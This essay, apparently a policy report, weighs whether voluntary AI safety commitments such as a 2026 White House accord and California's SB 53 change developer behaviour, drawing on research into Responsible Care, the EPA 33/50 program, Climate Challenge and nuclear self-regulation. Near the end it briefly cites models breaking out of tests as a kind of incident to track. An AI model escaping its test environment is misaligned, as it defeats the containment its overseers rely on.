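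OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 is harder to interpret. Its framework called for a halt at the Critical level, but the pause came a month after the Hugging Face breach, when the company was facing investigations in several states. It might have slowed down without any framework. The framework may still have helped staff who wanted a pause argue for one, but this is a single case with several possible causes.

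Some disclosures match the timing of laws better than the timing of companies' promises. xAI published its overdue framework in August 2025, the month the EU's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models. The law may have prompted the disclosure, but this is only one company, and public criticism of the delay could also explain the timing. Mistral, by contrast, is based in France and subject to the same European rules, but it still had no public framework in June 2026.

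California's SB 53 clearly led to new documents, such as the separate frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for it. It also requires summaries of the risks from internal use, which none of the companies had promised in 2023 or 2024. There is much less evidence that the law changed how the companies build models.

### Responsible Care

Researchers have measured the effects of voluntary programs much better in industries that must report their pollution. The best-known case is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association created in 1989. A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

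Members of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But the codes did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Each member graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

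King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, tested whether the program worked. They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports that federal law required. Their method had four steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
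2. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each one was above or below that level.
3. They combined these results into a score for each company.
4. They compared how fast members and non-members improved, taking account of size, public visibility and how dirty their part of the industry was.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members. In some of the statistical models, members improved more slowly, but that result disappeared when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company or facility over time. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that joining made companies better, though it doesn't prove that joining made them worse.

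The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, so an association that reported only this total could have presented the program as a success.

Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss this benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier relative to non-members than they were.

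Membership could protect a bad company because outsiders had trouble telling members apart. After an accident, the company could argue that it had followed accepted industry practice. An AI developer could make the same argument in court by citing the White House accord. Its signers all promise similar controls but publish little that would distinguish a thorough company from a careless one.

Responsible Care later became stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to the researchers that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security program with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited the research with helping to improve the program. The reforms came more than a decade after the program began, and after outsiders had used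 compulsory data to show that it was not working.

### The 33/50 program

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies reached the second goal a year early. But the agency measured the cuts from 1988, so cuts companies had made in the three years before the program existed also counted toward the goals.

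Economists have disagreed about how much of the rest the program caused. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon, in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 and adjusted for the kinds of company that joined. They found that joining reduced releases. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna, in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (2007), instead attributed the fall in emissions to a trend that had started before the program.

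The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened without the program, which data on the participants alone can't settle. Similarly, if a White House official announces in 2028 that the AI accord's signers do twice as much outside testing as in 2023, most of that increase could have happened before they signed.

### Early and late joiners of Climate Challenge

Under the Climate Challenge program, American electric utilities promised the Department of Energy that they would limit their greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. The utilities hoped to avoid regulation, and the department said openly that a successful voluntary effort might make a law unnecessary. Each utility set its own target, faced no penalty for missing it, and could leave the program at any time.

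Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities: 62 that joined at the official launch in March 1995, 21 that joined later and 49 that stayed out. Because the utilities chose whether to join, they estimated how likely each one was to join early, late or not at all, based on factors such as political pressure in its state and its past spending on pollution controls. They then tested whether those probabilities predicted each utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

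Participants as a whole did not do significantly better than non-participants, with an estimated relative reduction of 1.6%. The estimate for early joiners was 14.1%, while late joiners did not differ significantly from the utilities that stayed out.

The early joiners had helped to negotiate the program, were better known, and faced more pressure from politicians and regulators. The late joiners had beforehand spent less on pollution controls than even the non-participants. They also had little to fear from doing nothing, because the program already looked like a success. In October 1996, the department announced that participants had pledged cuts equal to almost half of what the United States had promised internationally. But staying out could be embarrassing. One nonprofit put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters partly because it had not joined.

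The estimate for early joiners is the most encouraging result in these studies, but it depends on how well the researchers removed the effects of selection. A utility that had already bought cleaner equipment and planned to buy more would probably have joined early, and would probably have cut its emissions even without the program. The researchers could adjust for past spending, but not for plans they couldn't see.

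The first group of companies to sign the 2023 AI commitments also scored better than later signers, but nobody has made even this imperfect adjustment for AI.

### Self-policing under inspection

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to learn when companies follow through on a promise to police themselves. Under an EPA policy, a facility that found, reported and corrected its own violations could receive a lower penalty. Using the policy also signaled a commitment to keep watching for problems.

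Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely inspected both them and their competitors, or if they had volunteered without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

The finding about threats seems to contradict the idea that companies behave better under pressure. A likely explanation is that a company under a specific threat may sign whatever makes the threat go away and then have little reason to keep its commitment, while regular inspections give it a reason every year. Facilities that volunteer without being pushed were also probably more willing to begin with, which may explain part of the difference.

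This matters for the White House accord because the companies signed it after a series of public incidents and with the president personally involved, but no inspector visits them to check compliance. The research on air pollution suggests that this is a poor combination, though officials who buy the companies' products can informally keep up some of the pressure.

### Promising in order to avoid a law

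Companies often regulate themselves because they fear that the government will do it otherwise. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) developed an economic theory of when this works. To win a new law, people have to organize, learn about the subject and lobby legislators. In the theory, companies can discourage them by voluntarily doing just enough that a campaign for a law is no longer worth the effort.

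Suppose a law would bring the public safety benefits worth $100 million, and a successful campaign for it would cost $30 million. The public would gain $70 million overall. Now suppose the companies voluntarily provide safeguards worth *V* million dollars. A law would then add only 100 - *V*, so the campaign is worth running only if:

100 - *V* > 30, or *V* < 70

The companies can prevent the law by offering safeguards worth $70 million, which leaves the public no worse off than if it had campaigned and won. The companies are better off if the safeguards cost them less than obeying the law and fighting the campaign. On this reading, a voluntary commitment is a real gain that avoids a wasteful political fight.

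The theory has some support. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut toxic releases when the threat of regulation rose, which they measured by growth in membership in conservation groups. But Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that membership in the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had no effect on whether utilities joined Climate Challenge, and pressure from legislators and regulators seems to have mattered more to that decision.

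The good result depends on the public knowing what the companies' safeguards are worth. Suppose people believe the safeguards are worth $70 million, but the true value is $20 million. If people give up the campaign, they end up with $20 million instead of $70 million, so the promise has cost them $50 million. The same thing happens if the safeguards are worth $70 million at first and the companies quietly weaken them after the campaign disbands.

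Whether a weak promise helps or harms the public also depends on what Congress would otherwise have done. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may turn to weak voluntary programs because political opposition makes stronger measures impossible. If no campaign for a law could have succeeded, voluntary safeguards worth $20 million are a $20 million gain.

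| Value of the voluntary safeguards | A campaign for a law would have succeeded | No law was possible |
|---|---|---|
| $70 million | No gain or loss to the public | Gain of $70 million |
| $20 million, but the public believes $70 million | Loss of $50 million | Gain of $20 million |

Useful voluntary commitments can still delay better regulation. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) find in a theoretical model that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that voluntary action may bring smaller benefits than the regulation it replaces, and that these benefits depend on companies making a genuine effort.

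Experiments have tested whether promises weaken demand for laws. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less interested in strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that announcements of new corporate practices sometimes increased support for a law requiring them, depending on people's politics, perhaps because the announcements drew attention to the problem.

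### Have AI promises delayed AI laws?

The AI companies' voluntary commitments probably displaced little federal legislation in 2023, because Congress was divided and had no frontier safety bill close to passing. They seem to have helped at the state level, because a law like SB 53 is easier to pass when several companies have already shown they can do much of what it requires.

The timing in 2026 fits the theory of self-regulation better. News of the Senate's draft bill came out on 14 September, and the six companies signed the White House accord 15 days later. But the summer's incidents could explain both events. Some signers have also been asking for legislation, which suggests they aren't trying to prevent it. OpenAI wanted a stronger SB 53, and Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill. Still, companies may ask for legislation because they prefer a law they helped write to the one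 they would otherwise get.

The accord could do more harm than the 2023 promises did, because the chance of a federal law is now higher. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and the accord's first deadlines fall just before and just after. If six companies can announce new auditors and board meetings that month, some legislators may decide to hold off on a law. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that these announcements would be less persuasive without Microsoft and Amazon, which haven't signed. But most voters may not notice their absence from a list that includes Google, Meta and OpenAI.

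Whether waiting would be a mistake depends partly on the president, who opposes federal legislation and could veto a bill. If no law can pass before 2029, the public loses little from the accord, even if it achieves little. But states can still act, and a promise that persuaded a governor to veto a stronger state bill would leave the public worse off.

### The conditions for success

Nuclear power is the main example of self-regulation that seems to have worked. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

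The institute had several advantages over Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and regulation limited the competition between them. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute and was what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored the institute's advice therefore risked losing its right to run a plant.

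In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) names three problems a voluntary program must overcome. Companies with poor practices may join to improve their image (adverse selection), members may stop trying once they join (moral hazard), and companies outside the program may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). Outside checks and penalties help with the first two problems, while free riding is easier to overcome in a small industry or under a credible threat of a law that would cover every company.

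According to the Tuck School of Business article, successful programs also give members a forum for negotiating and changing the rules. The table compares the White House accord with these conditions.

| Condition | What the accord has | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Credible threat of law | A new Congress and active state legislatures, but a president who opposes federal legislation | Partly |
| Outside verification | An auditor that each company chooses, with no common standard and no duty to publish | Partly |
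| Sanctions | No stated penalty, although officials could use contracts or export controls informally | Mostly not |
| Few companies | Six signers, but Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers are outside | Partly |
| A forum for changing the rules | Regular meetings on standards, and a federal task force that works with the companies' industry group | Yes |

The accord's weakest point is its sanctions. It has few members, like the nuclear institute, but its sanctions for a member that does nothing are weak, like Responsible Care's. Its auditors could make it much stronger than Responsible Care was in the 1990s, when members graded themselves. But King and Lenox suggest that the outsiders who check a program should also impose the penalties. An auditor that a company hires, pays and can replace has no power to punish that company, and may hesitate to write a report that would lose it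 the company's business.

The accord would come closer to the nuclear model, without a new licensing system, if auditors could send serious findings directly to a federal agency with the power to stop a release. Congress would have to give the agency that power, since the task force that oversees the accord doesn't have it. The FRONTIER Act, if it became law, would create such a power for imminent catastrophic risks.

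### Where the comparison with AI fails

Pollution is much easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe. A factory emits something every day, so a year of reports shows whether it is improving. Severe AI accidents are rare, and a year without one shows very little. Suppose each of the accord's six signers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and the accord cuts that to 0.5%. The chance that none of them causes one is:

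- without the accord: 0.99^6 = about 94%
- with the accord: 0.995^6 = about 97%

The accord would have halved the risk of a major incident, but with or without it, the most likely outcome is a year without one. Researchers would therefore have to study smaller incidents, such as models breaking out of tests. Companies choose whether to disclose those incidents, whereas the law required chemical companies to report their emissions.

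Chemical companies also knew how to pollute less, such as by installing scrubbers or changing a solvent, and the main question was whether they would pay for it. AI developers don't yet know which safeguards will work on much more capable models, so a company could keep all its promises in good faith and still not make its models safe. The studies of pollution are too optimistic a guide in that respect.

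AI also changes faster than the power and chemical industries. Utilities ran roughly the same power plants throughout the five or so years of Climate Challenge, and Responsible Care took more than a decade to add outside verification. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in a year. By the time a study as thorough as King and Lenox's came out, the companies would probably have rewritten the policies it examined.

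Other differences make voluntary commitments more likely to succeed in AI. The leaders of several AI companies say publicly that their products could cause a catastrophe, which few chemical executives would have said about theirs. A serious accident could ruin a company that depends on a handful of models. Thousands of AI employees also care about safety and can change jobs easily, so a company that breaks its promises may lose people it needs. None of the studies of older industries measured the effect of such employees.

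The number of AI developers is too small for the statistics these studies used. King and Lenox studied thousands of facilities, while the accord has six signers. But researchers could learn more from the accord than they have from the 2023 commitments if they record baseline figures now. For each signer, and for Microsoft and Amazon, they could note how many days outside testers had with the last few models before release, and how many days after release the safety reports appeared. If the signers' figures improved in 2027 and the other two companies' did not, that would be some evidence that the accord had made a difference.
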